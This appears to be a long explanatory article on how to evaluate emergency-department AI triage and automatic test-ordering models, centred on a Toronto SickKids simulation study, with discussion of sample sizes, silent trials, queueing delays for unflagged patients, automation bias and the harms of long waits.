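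Narrower triggers are more precise but find fewer errors. HealthDay's *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* reports results from the US Veterans Affairs health system. A trigger for patients at high risk of stroke flagged only 203 records and was right for 47% of them, which implies about 95 missed opportunities. The trigger for unexpected returns flagged 116,785 records and was right for 11%, which implies nearly 13,000.

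### Why "unnecessary" is as hard to count

A normal result doesn't make a test unnecessary, so a reviewer can't identify unnecessary tests from their results. The yield, the share of tests that find disease, is more informative about a group. If the testing threshold is a 2% risk of disease, a yield of 0.2% would suggest a lot of over-testing. But a yield above the threshold doesn't rule out over-testing. If half the patients tested had a 5.5% risk and half had a 0.5% risk, the yield would be 3%, even though the second half should not have been tested.

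Developers often avoid the problem by training a model to predict what clinicians ordered. The Toronto study counted a flag as correct if the child went on to have the test. Suppose clinicians X-ray 100 children with sore arms, and 40 of the X-rays are needless. A model that flags exactly those 100 children gets a perfect PPV, because the 40 needless X-rays count as correct. If it also flags a child whom the clinicians should have X-rayed but didn't, that counts as a false positive. Comparing flags with clinicians' orders is a reasonable way to check that an early-order tool only brings forward tests that would have happened anyway. It doesn't show that the tests were worth doing, and a model trained this way would keep ordering them after clinicians had learned to order fewer.

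Models trained on diagnoses can underestimate risk in patients whom doctors test too rarely. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that developers commonly label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women for heart disease less often than men at the same risk, more of the women's disease goes unrecorded, and the model may learn that women are at lower risk, leading doctors who follow it to test women even less.

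The paper also shows that unequal testing does not always produce this gap. If two groups have the same mix of characteristics, and patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both groups, a model will rank patients equally well in both. Real groups usually differ, for example because heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women than in men. The result applies to ranking, not calibration.

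### How many patients it takes

Even with perfect follow-up, only a large study can show that misses are rare. Suppose a study follows n patients whom a model rated as low-risk and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any miss rate up to about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.5% takes about 600 patients with no misses.

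Which 600 patients a study needs depends on the rate it measures. It needs 600 people sent home to show that fewer than 0.5% of them were misses, but 600 sick people to show that a model misses fewer than 0.5% of the sick. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 600 sick people takes 30,000 visits.

Incomplete follow-up weakens the result further. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If a study could detect only 68% of misses because the other patients went elsewhere for care, zero misses in 600 patients would rule out only miss rates above about 0.74%.

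The trigger studies reviewed too few charts without a trigger to show how many errors the triggers miss. In a companion paper on the same 124,053 visits, *Identifying diagnostic errors in the emergency department using trigger-based strategies* (Mahajan, Bellolio and colleagues, 2025), reviewers screened 251 charts without a trigger, read 34 of them closely and found no errors. The paper reports a negative predictive value of 100%, meaning that every visit without a trigger was free of error. By the rule of three, the true error rate in these visits could be as high as 1.2%, even if the first screening overlooked nothing. That would be about 1,400 errors across the 118,262 visits without a trigger, compared with roughly 400 among the flagged visits, so the flagged visits could include anywhere from less than a quarter of all errors to every one.

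Comparing two miss rates takes more patients than excluding one. To have an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)², or about 2,300 patients.

For 0.5% against 1%, it needs about 4,700.

Trials that randomise whole hospitals need even more patients. Patients at the same hospital share its staff and habits, so their outcomes are not independent, as the statistics text *Chapter 13 Some special designs* explains. The required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike patients at the same hospital are. With 250 patients per hospital, the required number rises from 2,300 to about 8,100 if the ICC is 0.01, but only to about 2,900 if it is 0.001.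 The sample size therefore depends heavily on the ICC, which investigators have to guess in advance.

Adding patients can't make up for having too few hospitals. At an intracluster correlation coefficient of 0.01, six hospitals per group provide at most as much information as 600 independent patients, however many they enrol. RAPIDx AI, a trial of software to help doctors interpret raised troponin, had six hospitals per group (Medical Xpress, 2024). The American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) reports no increased risk of adverse events, but the small number of hospitals limits how reassuring that finding is.

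### What each type of study can show

Simulating a tool on past records is the least expensive way to estimate what it would do. Investigators run the model on old visits, apply a threshold, and calculate how many tests it would have ordered and how much sooner it would have ordered them. They can include hundreds of thousands of visits, which helps in studying rare conditions. But the patients in those records all had ordinary care, so the estimated time saved assumes that staff would have followed the model and the laboratory would have kept up.

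An accuracy study compares the model's output with a reference, such as a final diagnosis or an expert panel's acuity level. It can estimate sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV), as long as the reference covers patients the model didn't flag. It can't show whether the model improved patients' outcomes, because a correct flag doesn't help the patient if staff ignore it or had already recognized the problem.

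In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients while staff can't see its output. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as vital signs that reach the computer an hour late or a change in the kinds of patients arriving. It is also the last good opportunity to measure accuracy, because once staff act on the output, they alter the outcomes used to score it. If a flag leads to early antibiotics and the patient never needs intensive care, the flag can look like a false positive.

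Before-and-after studies measure how real waiting times and test counts changed when a hospital started using a tool. Other changes can also affect the results, such as a department hiring nurses in the same month or the winter influenza season ending. Hospitals also tend to buy a tool when their waits are unusually long, and such waits often shorten anyway. Researchers can rule out these explanations more easily if they include comparison hospitals that did not adopt the tool, or several years of earlier data. Missed diagnoses are harder to compare over time than waits, because a hospital that has just installed a triage model may also start looking for errors more carefully.

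Randomisation deals with most of these problems, since chance decides who gets the tool. Investigators can randomise individual patients for an early-order tool. This doesn't work well for an urgency tool, because moving one patient up the queue pushes others back, including patients in the comparison group. The tool could then seem to help simply by making the comparison group wait longer. Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole hospitals or shifts, but the trial then has to be larger. Most trials are big enough to detect a change in waiting times or in the number of tests, which every patient contributes to, but they could easily fail to detect a doubling of a 1% miss rate.

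## A simulation on past records: automatic test orders for children in Toronto

The waiting times and model inputs described earlier come from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Singh and colleagues used its records to simulate a tool that orders tests early without approval from a nurse or doctor. The team believes the standard pathway protects the children the models miss.

### How the models work

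The records cover all 77,219 visits from July 2018 to June 2019, by children with an average age of 5.4. The team put the visits in date order, trained the models on the first 55%, tuned them on the next 15% and tested them on the last 30%. A random split would have trained the models on some visits that happened after the ones used to test them, but a hospital would only have past visits to train on. If visits were spread evenly over the year, the test period ran from mid-March to the end of June. The published accuracy therefore comes from spring and early summer, and a single year of data can't show whether a model trained in one winter still works in the next.

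The study covers six tests: abdominal ultrasound, ECG, urine dipstick, testicular ultrasound, forearm X-ray and a blood test for bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice. Each test has its own model, which predicts a diagnosis. The forearm model, for example, estimates the chance that the child's final diagnosis will be a wrist fracture, a buckle fracture (a compressed, bulging bone) or a fracture of either forearm bone. If the estimate is above the threshold, the software orders an X-ray.

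The models predict final diagnoses, which vary less than test orders with the habits of whoever is on shift. Predicting the test directly would have been simpler, but one doctor might X-ray a mildly sore arm that another would leave alone, and a model trained on orders would learn a blend of their habits. The drawback of using diagnoses is that a child whose X-ray usefully ruled out a fracture counts as a negative example in training, so the forearm model will flag similar children only if they resemble those with fractures.

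The team trained three types of model for each test: logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network with five layers. Some diagnoses were very rare, such as the forearm diagnoses, which were made in only 190 visits in the year, about one in 400. A model could be almost always right by never predicting a fracture, so the team gave rare cases extra weight in training. This weighting usually pushes the predicted risks above the real ones, so a hospital would need to recalibrate these models before using a threshold from the C / (C + B) formula.

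To see what the models relied on, the team calculated how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Most of the results make clinical sense. A triage note that mentions concern about appendicitis raises the predicted chance of an abdominal ultrasound, and the absence of abdominal pain lowers it. But the key to the charts of the 20 most important inputs also lists the visit's record number, so at least one model seems to have used it. Record numbers rise with each arrival, so they only show when a child came, and every future patient will have a higher number than any in the training data. A hospital should remove an input like that before using the model.

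### Accuracy at the chosen thresholds

The neural networks had the highest PPV for all six tests. The table shows their results and the average time from the end of triage to a clinician's order.

| Test | Visits with the test or a matching diagnosis | Minutes from triage to order | PPV | Sensitivity | Excess-testing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal ultrasound | 2,709 | 163 | 86% | 10% | 1.02 |
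| ECG | 2,032 | 136 | 84% | 60% | 1.12 |
| Urine dipstick | 9,631 | 183 | 91% | 30% | 1.03 |
| Testicular ultrasound | 460 | 78 | 88% | 40% | 1.06 |
| Bilirubin | 1,344 | 131 | 94% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Forearm X-ray | 1,038 | 123 | 77% | 10% | 1.03 |

Low sensitivity was a deliberate trade-off for a high PPV. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Machine learning makes progress in care at Ontario hospitals* (2020), Devin Singh, the emergency physician who leads the project, said that a model might act only when it is 99% certain. He said it would miss "a bunch of cases", but staff could trust it enough to automate the order. The published thresholds are looser, since between 6% and 23% of flags are wrong.

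For the team's first version, reported in *Machine Learning Based Medical Directives at Triage in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2019), Singh, McLean and colleagues had instead set thresholds to find as many cases as possible. Their pneumonia model caught 77% of cases but also flagged 16% of the children without pneumonia. They thought the model needed more work because each flag would lead to a chest X-ray. The 2022 study has no pneumonia model.

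All six neural networks have a high AUROC, between 0.88 and 0.99. The forearm X-ray model has an AUROC of 0.98 but finds only 10% of its cases, because so few children need the X-ray. About 76,000 visits involved neither a forearm X-ray nor a matching diagnosis. If the model flagged 1% of those, it would order about 760 extra X-rays, compared with 1,038 visits that warranted one by the study's definition. To keep the PPV high, the team had to set a threshold at which the model flags very few visits.

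There are two reasons to treat the PPVs as less certain than they look. First, the sensitivities are round numbers, identical for all three types of model. If the team had fixed the thresholds before the test, the sensitivities would have been uneven, such as 57% for one model and 63% for another. The team therefore seems to have chosen the thresholds using the test data, which would make the PPVs slightly too high. It would also mean that the test doesn't show how well a threshold fixed in advance would perform.

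The published margins of error are also too narrow. The forearm model's PPV is reported as 77%, plus or minus half a percentage point. But the test period would have contained only about 40 flags for forearm X-rays, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 88%. The team drew 1,000 random resamples of its test data, and the published margins are about the right size for the uncertainty in the average of those resamples, which shrinks as the number of resamples grows. The bilirubin PPV is much better established, at roughly 91% to 96%, because it is based on nearly 400 flags.

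The number of unneeded tests also depends on the model. At the same 90% sensitivity for bilirubin, the random forest had a PPV of 76% and would order about 380 unneeded blood tests over a year, compared with about 80 for the neural network.

### How many children would get a test sooner

The study's main result is that the tool "may help streamline care for 22.3% of all patient visits". The six counts of eligible visits in the table add up to 17,214, which is 22.3% of 77,219, so the figure is the share of visits at which a child had one of the tests or a matching diagnosis. The models would reach that many children only if they identified every eligible child, and at the published thresholds they miss most of them. The true share of eligible visits is also somewhat lower than 22.3%, because a child who had both a urine test and an abdominal ultrasound counts twice.

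Multiplying each test's eligible visits by the model's sensitivity gives a more realistic number. Singh and colleagues did this for urine tests alone and got about 2,900 children, or 3.8% of all patients. The table below extends this calculation to the other five tests. The totals are calculated from the published results and do not appear in the study.

| Test | Correct early orders per year | Extra tests per year |
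|---|---|---|
| Abdominal ultrasound | 271 | 44 |
| ECG | 1,219 | 232 |
| Urine dipstick | 2,889 | 286 |
| Testicular ultrasound | 184 | 25 |
| Bilirubin | 1,210 | 77 |
| Forearm X-ray | 104 | 31 |
| Total | 5,877 | 695 |

About 5,900 correct early orders would cover at most 7.6% of visits, about a third of the headline figure. The share would be lower if some children received more than one of these orders. Nearly half of the orders are for urine tests, and the forearm and abdominal ultrasound models together account for about one in sixteen.

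The time saved needs a similar correction. The study's average of 165 minutes covers all children who had one of the six tests. The average falls to 157 minutes when weighted by the early orders the models would place. The total time saved comes to about 12 minutes per visit across all 77,219 visits. Even this estimate assumes that flagged children would otherwise have waited as long as everyone else who had the test. The models flag the clearest cases, and a child with obvious signs of appendicitis may well see a doctor sooner than average.

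These minutes measure only how much earlier a test could be ordered. When the child goes home also depends on the laboratory, the scanner and the wait for a doctor. SickKids' *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI* nevertheless states that the team expects to speed up care for "over 22 per cent" of emergency patients and to save them an average of two to three hours in the department. TechTarget reported that the models had "helped improve test ordering", although they had run only on old records.

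Singh has since given a different number, in A Dose of Optimism's March 2026 podcast episode *Optimistic Canadians*. He said that five models, each catching between 10% and 40% of the children who need the test, could automate "just under 24% of testing" for emergency patients. That is plausible if he meant a quarter of those five kinds of test, but the figure can't be a share of all patients, because most children who come to the department need none of those tests.

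### Why the tool adds tests and removes none

Singh and colleagues measured over-testing with a ratio:

Excess testing = (TP + FN + FP) / (TP + FN) = 1 + FP / (TP + FN)

TP + FN counts all eligible children, flagged or missed, and represents the tests that happen without the tool. The numerator adds the wrongly flagged children (FP) to this total, because eligible children still get their tests, at triage if flagged or later if missed. Since FP can't be negative, the ratio can't fall below 1, so at best the tool orders no extra tests.

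By this measure the models did well. The 695 extra tests amount to about 4% of the 17,214 eligible visits, and to roughly one unneeded test for every eight or nine correct early orders. Many parents would probably accept that ratio for a urine sample in a cup. The team argues that automatic X-rays must not have a high false-positive rate because of the radiation, yet the forearm model has the lowest PPV of the six, with only about three correct X-rays for each unneeded one.

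The forearm model's ratio of 1.03 doesn't show this, because the ratio also depends on how many children the model flags. A model that flags very few can't add many tests, however often it is wrong. If the forearm model found 60% of eligible children at the same PPV, its ratio would be 1.18. The ratio helps estimate a hospital's extra workload, but the PPV is more useful to a parent deciding whether to accept the X-ray.

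The paper concludes that a hospital can automate test orders "without overtesting". This is too strong, even setting aside the 695 extra tests, because every needless test that clinicians order now would still go ahead, some of them sooner. The models reduce testing only in comparison with a broader rule, such as a nurse directive to test the urine of every child with a fever. Hospitals that would otherwise adopt such a directive might do less testing with the models, but the study doesn't compare the two. Early results could also persuade a doctor to skip a later test, which a simulation on past records can't detect.

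The 2019 version included a model meant to prevent tests. It predicted bronchiolitis, a chest infection in infants for which doctors tend to order too many tests, so that doctors could move straight to supportive care. The model identified 93% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other children. If doctors had used it to rule out tests, some of the wrongly flagged children could have missed a test they needed. The 2022 study dropped bronchiolitis and kept only models for ordering tests.

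### What counts as a correct flag

The models predict diagnoses, but the team used a more generous scoring rule that counted a flag as correct if the child had a matching diagnosis or if a clinician ordered the test. The rule combines several kinds of "correct" flag that differ in their value to a patient.

A correct flag can be for a child who had the test and turned out not to have the condition. In the year studied, 1,271 visits ended with a diagnosis linked to the urine test, while the urine model would make about 2,889 correct flags. At least 56% of those flags would therefore be for children without such a diagnosis, even if the model found all the children who had one. For bilirubin, the minimum is 82%. The scoring counts all of these tests as successes, whether or not they were needed.

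The same issue affects the comparison with clinicians. Singh and colleagues estimate that 11% of the urine tests clinicians ordered led to a linked diagnosis, while the model's PPV was 91%. The 11% counts only diagnoses, whereas the 91% also counts tests, so the gap doesn't mean the model is eight times better at choosing whom to test. The team warns that its estimate for clinicians is a rough aid and shouldn't be the sole benchmark.

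The 2019 version, which counted only diagnoses, gives a better idea of how many children flagged for urine tests would have a urinary infection. Its model caught 80% of these infections and wrongly flagged 6% of other children. With 1,271 infections in 77,219 visits, this would mean about 1,000 correct flags and 4,600 wrong ones, for a PPV of 18%. The stricter threshold in 2022 must have raised the PPV, but part of the increase to 91% comes from the change in scoring, and the published results don't show how much.

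A correct flag is more of a problem when the child arrives already diagnosed. Other hospitals send patients to SickKids after scanning them, and the study's count of tests leaves out those scans. Suppose a community hospital finds appendicitis on ultrasound and sends the child to SickKids. The diagnosis is in the triage note, so the model predicts appendicitis and the software orders a second ultrasound. If the surgeons don't need it, the scan is unnecessary and could delay the operation. The scoring rule would still count the order as correct, because the child has appendicitis.

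This could badly distort the abdominal ultrasound results. The published counts imply that 450 visits had a matching diagnosis but no ultrasound ordered in the department. The model makes only about 271 correct flags a year, so all of them could in principle be for children who didn't need the scan. That is unlikely, but the model was trained to find diagnoses, and a diagnosis written in the triage note is the easiest kind to find. For testicular ultrasound, 113 of the 460 eligible visits had a diagnosis and no test. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by blocking automatic orders for transferred patients. It would also need to score those patients separately to learn how accurate the models are for everyone else.

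The scoring rule also makes sensitivity harder to interpret, but here it makes the models look worse. Only 190 of the 1,038 eligible forearm visits had one of the fractures the model is meant to detect. A perfect fracture detector that flagged nobody else would have a sensitivity of 18%. The model's 10% could therefore mean it detects about half of the fractures or very few. The study doesn't report sensitivity for the diagnoses alone.

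### More false alarms for girls

The team checked whether the models made more errors for one sex. For each sex, it divided the number of false positives by the number of eligible children. The rates differed by 0.04 for urine tests and by 0.021 for abdominal ultrasound, and both differences were statistically significant. When the team split the children by age, the only significant difference left was that the urine model made more false positives for girls aged 2 to 10 than for boys of the same age.

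A gap of 0.04 is large relative to the urine model's average rate of about 0.03. If girls had the higher rate overall, as they did between ages 2 and 10, they would probably get most of the 286 unneeded urine tests, which could mean a catheter for the youngest girls.

Singh and colleagues don't identify a cause. Urinary infections are more common in girls than in boys at these ages, so the model may have learned to treat being a girl, or something that goes with it, as a sign of infection. It could then flag girls with vague symptoms whom a doctor would not have tested. The team suggests changing the weights used in training or building separate models for girls and boys. A simpler option would be a stricter threshold for girls in this age group, which would reduce their false alarms, but fewer of them would get an early test.

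The hospital did not record race or ethnicity at the time, so nobody could check for differences between ethnic groups. The team planned to repeat the analysis once the hospital had collected this information. The models did use the family's preferred language and the distance from home to hospital, which can both be rough proxies for ethnicity or income. The lack of a significant difference for the rarer tests is only weak reassurance, because a few dozen flags can reveal only a very large gap.

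### Silent trials since 2022

Plans to use the models on patients have been delayed repeatedly. In October 2020, Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that SickKids expected to start using the test-ordering model that year. Families in the waiting area would get a message explaining which tests the software had ordered and what to do next. The paper on the simulation, published in March 2022, still described a clinical trial as a future step.

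By March 2025 most of the hospital's triage models were in silent trials. Robert Greer, the technical director of its AI programme, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025) that the models were awaiting final approval and should be in clinical use "by early next year". He called the hospital "somewhat conservative" about deploying such models and complained about a lack of government funding.

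The latest detailed account is a March 2026 interview in which Singh told the podcast A Dose of Optimism that the test-ordering models had been in a silent trial for almost two years and "work incredibly well". He gave no accuracy figures from the trial. He said approval would mean giving an algorithm the legal authority to order care for a child, with no human in the loop except the patient and family. Under a medical directive, by contrast, the nurse can at least notice when the rule doesn't fit the child.

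Other automated tools from Singh's group are in use at the hospital. One alerts the psychiatry team when a child arrives in a mental health crisis, before an emergency doctor has seen them. Others prompt staff when a child with sickle cell disease has waited too long in pain, or when a boy with signs of a twisted testicle has gone an hour without being seen or having an ultrasound ordered. They run on software from Hero AI, a company Singh co-founded and leads. According to *‘We’re improving patient safety’*, an undated University of Toronto profile of him, the company hopes to deploy tools that predict which tests a patient needs.

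As of early December 2026, neither SickKids nor Singh's team appears to have published results from the silent trial, and there is no public report of the models ordering a test for a patient. In early 2026, six British hospitals agreed to work with SickKids on AI. The announcement mentioned emergency department tools but gave no results for test ordering. In October, *Families of Wes Hall, Patsy Anderson make $3-million donation* (Nichols, 2026) reported new money for the AI programme, which still "looks to deploy" AI in clinical care. There is little evidence from other children's hospitals either. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026), a systematic review of studies published up to the end of 2025, found only two paediatric studies of prediction models and called the evidence for children sparse.

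A two-year silent trial should settle several doubts about the simulation, because it would cover two winters, use thresholds fixed in advance and include far more than 40 forearm flags. The results would be most useful if they separated transferred patients from the rest and reported both how many flagged children had the disease and how many had the test. Silent trials don't always measure such things. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a review that found no formal guidelines for running these trials, and found that some reported only measures with no clinical use.

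Publication matters more than usual here because Singh both co-leads SickKids' internal AI service and is chief executive of a company that sells hospital automation. SickKids requires that service to assess every AI system before clinical use. With published figures, outside researchers could check whether the models are accurate enough to order tests without a clinician's approval.

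## What happens to patients the model misses

Singh and colleagues designed their tool so that a child it doesn't flag stays on the standard pathway, which they say remains to "safely ensure cases are not being missed". The reasoning is that a child the model misses is no worse off than today, because they still see the same nurse, wait in the same room and have the test when a clinician orders it. Some children are tested sooner and none are tested later, so even a model that finds one case in ten would be worth having if it rarely raised false alarms.

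The argument works only if:

- early orders for flagged patients don't push unflagged patients back in the queue for the test
- staff don't take a missing flag as a sign that the patient is well
- the hospital keeps enough skilled staff to catch what the model misses.

If all of this holds, the tool leaves unflagged patients no worse off than before. The standard pathway could still be dangerous, so to call these patients safe, a hospital also has to show that ordinary waits do little harm.

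### Early orders and the queue for a scan

Suppose a hospital has one ultrasound room, which scans three patients an hour in the order that requests arrive. A doctor orders a scan for a girl the model did not flag. If the model has already ordered scans for two children who would otherwise have been scanned after her, she waits an extra 40 minutes.

Early orders can also shorten her wait. If the room was empty that morning and the model filled it with children whom doctors would have sent in the afternoon, fewer people are ahead of her. A false positive has no such upside, because it adds a scan that nobody would have ordered. The damage depends on how busy the room is. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and scans vary in length, the average wait is

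ρ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of requests per hour, μ is the number of patients the room can scan per hour, and ρ is λ/μ, the share of the time the room is busy. With μ at 3, a room that is busy half the time has an average wait of 20 minutes, and 2% more requests add less than a minute. In a room that is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 80 minutes, and 2% more requests add about 9.

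In Toronto the effect would probably be small. At the published thresholds, the two ultrasound models would place about 520 orders a year, or three every two days, so a child would rarely have two of them just ahead in the queue. The effect could be larger at a hospital that loosened the thresholds or automated many more kinds of scan.

The best estimates of how much longer unflagged patients wait come from radiology, where software already moves suspicious scans to the front of the reading queue. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a department in which one radiologist reads brain scans and is busy 80% of the time. The team works at the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears such software for sale. In the simplest version, the software flagged scans that suggested a blocked major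 artery, and nothing flagged subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, those with a bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. At settings with more false alarms, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

On average, patients with a blocked artery were treated sooner, and the time they saved was greater than the delay for patients with a bleed. But the simulated department had about four bleeds for every blocked artery, so comparing the two averages makes the overall effect look better than it was. Adding a second tool to flag the bleeds removed the delay for those patients. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, which neither tool was designed to detect, still waited longer.

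An early-order tool should cause smaller delays than these, because its orders enter the queue sooner but get no priority in it. The simulation also has only one radiologist, which the team chose to estimate the largest possible effects. But *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, found that prioritising saves flagged patients the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. In the newer simulation, the delay to other patients grew along with the savings, so unflagged patients would be delayed most on days when waits were already long.

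*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared the earlier model's predictions with results from a real radiology department and found that the predicted and actual time savings matched. Mastrianni and colleagues could not get the data to check the predicted delays in the same way. A hospital with an early-order tool could check them fairly easily by comparing how long unflagged patients waited from order to scan before and after the tool went live.

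### How staff interpret a missing flag

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. When the model doesn't flag a patient, the risk is that staff will fail to act, but most experiments have tested whether people follow wrong advice.

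*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), the experiment closest to this problem, tested a system that withholds some of its predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, plausibly because clinicians took the lack of a warning as mild reassurance. If so, doctors could also be reassured when a child arrives in the examination room with no test result waiting.

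Wrong advice from AI can make doctors' diagnostic reasoning much worse. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the gap between the groups on those three was probably over 20 percentage points.

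Experience helps clinicians resist a model's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. The supposed AI was right on the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

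These figures probably overstate what would happen in an emergency department. A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software might have given it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by also running the software where doctors couldn't see it. Doctors matched its wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies showed automation bias and four did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job than when paid online participants judged things they knew little about.

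A missing flag is more reassuring when the model has higher sensitivity. If false alarms are rare, a missing flag multiplies the odds that a patient needs the test by about one minus the sensitivity. For a child with a 20% chance of needing a test, judged from information the model doesn't have, a missing flag from the Toronto forearm model, which finds 10% of cases, lowers that chance only to 18%. The chance falls to 13% with the testicular ultrasound model, which finds 40% of cases, and to 2.4% with the bilirubin model, which finds 90%.

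A doctor who is reassured when the forearm model doesn't flag a patient is mistaken. Relying on the bilirubin model could become a harder habit to break, because the lack of a flag usually is a good sign. Staff would learn to trust it and stop checking for themselves, which would make them less likely to catch the one in ten eligible children it misses.

### Staffing and skill

At the published thresholds, the Toronto models would place about a third of the orders for the six tests, so doctors would keep plenty of practice overall. Bilirubin is again the exception, because trainees would need to think of the test for only a tenth of the eligible children, who would tend to be the ones with unusual signs. Those trainees would be poorly prepared when the software is down and every child is back on the standard pathway.

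Researchers have mostly warned about loss of skill rather than measured it. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, says that trainees may get worse at thinking of possible diagnoses if they treat chatbots as answer engines, a concern it draws largely from opinion pieces and surveys. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports similar worries about clinicians who rely on software under time pressure. An automatic test order should weaken doctors' skills less than a tool that suggests a diagnosis, because it leaves the diagnosis to them.

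The estimated saving in Toronto was about 12 minutes per visit. If hospital managers treated that time as spare capacity and removed a nurse from the shift, unflagged children would wait longer than they did before the tool was introduced, and the tool's designers could no longer say that the pathway for these children was unchanged.

### How much harm ordinary waits do

In England, the standard pathway is often slow. The Washington Times (2026) reports that major emergency departments admitted, transferred or discharged 60.5% of patients within four hours in 2025. The national standard is 95%, which they last met in July 2015.

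Several large studies link long stays in emergency departments to deaths. *Corridor care and boarding harm*, a July 2026 overview on the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, summarises the best-known study, by Jones and colleagues (2022), which covered 5.2 million patients admitted through English emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. Deaths within 30 days began to exceed the expected number once patients had spent five hours in the department. Among those who waited 8 to 12 hours, there was one extra death for every 72 patients. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine used these results to estimate 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025.

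The Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) also included people who went home. It followed 6.7 million patients, excluding those in the most urgent category. Compared with patients who spent two hours in the department, the odds of death within 30 days were 1.6 times as high for those who spent six hours and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve. For 20-year-olds, the odds were 4.6 times as high at twelve hours, but their risk at two hours was only 0.02%, so the increase was roughly one death per 1,400 patients. Its preprint, *Association between time spent in the emergency department and 30-day mortality*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.48 to 1.68 for the six-hour figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the association. The statisticians don't claim that waiting caused the deaths,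 because they had no data on crowding and some patients stay longer because they need specialist care.

Much of the harm may come from the wait for a ward bed after a doctor has decided to admit the patient. Tests ordered at triage can speed up that decision, but they do little to shorten the wait that follows because they don't free beds. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) studied medical patients during this wait and estimated one extra death for every 69 who waited more than four hours. Each hour of waiting was associated with 2.15 more hours in hospital afterwards.

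Studies of the wait before a doctor's first assessment, or of very sick patients, are more reassuring. In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, that wait did not predict death in hospital (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04). *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found more deaths among intensive care patients who left the emergency department within four hours than among those who stayed longer, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. Staff move the sickest patients fastest, which can hide harm from waiting.

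Very long stays probably cause some deaths, but there is much weaker evidence that ordering a test an hour or two later does. Death is also a poor measure of harm to children, who rarely die after an emergency visit but can suffer lasting damage from a delay.

### Testicular torsion

In testicular torsion, the cord that carries blood to the testicle twists, and the testicle dies unless doctors untwist it in time. The Toronto model for testicular ultrasound leaves 60% of eligible boys unflagged, or about 276 a year. They wait for a clinician to order one, and the average time from triage to an ultrasound order is 78 minutes. Both figures include boys scanned for reasons other than torsion, and the average also includes boys the model would flag.

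JournalFeed's *Testicular Torsion Salvage at 24 Hours?* summarises a systematic review of how often the testicle survives:

| Duration of torsion | Testicles that survived |
|---|---|
| 0–6 hours | 97.2% |
| 7–12 hours | 79.3% |
| 13–18 hours | 61.3% |
| 19–24 hours | 42.5% |
| 25–48 hours | 24.4% |
| More than 48 hours | 7.4% |

Over the first day, survival falls by about 3 percentage points an hour, so a 78-minute delay would lead to the loss of about 4 more testicles for every 100 boys with torsion. This estimate is rough because the rows describe different boys and the twists vary. *Testicular torsion with preserved flow* notes that a testicle can die within four hours if it twists two full turns, or last for days if the twist is partial. Testicles that survive can also shrink. *Degrees of Testicular Atrophy Following Orchidopexy for Testicular Torsion* found that some shrank substantially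 even when surgeons operated four hours after the pain began.

The fallback argument is right that the model doesn't cause this loss, since an unflagged boy would have waited 78 minutes anyway. But if two early orders delayed his scan by another 40 minutes, the model would have caused that delay. At the same rate, about 2 more testicles would be lost per 100 boys.

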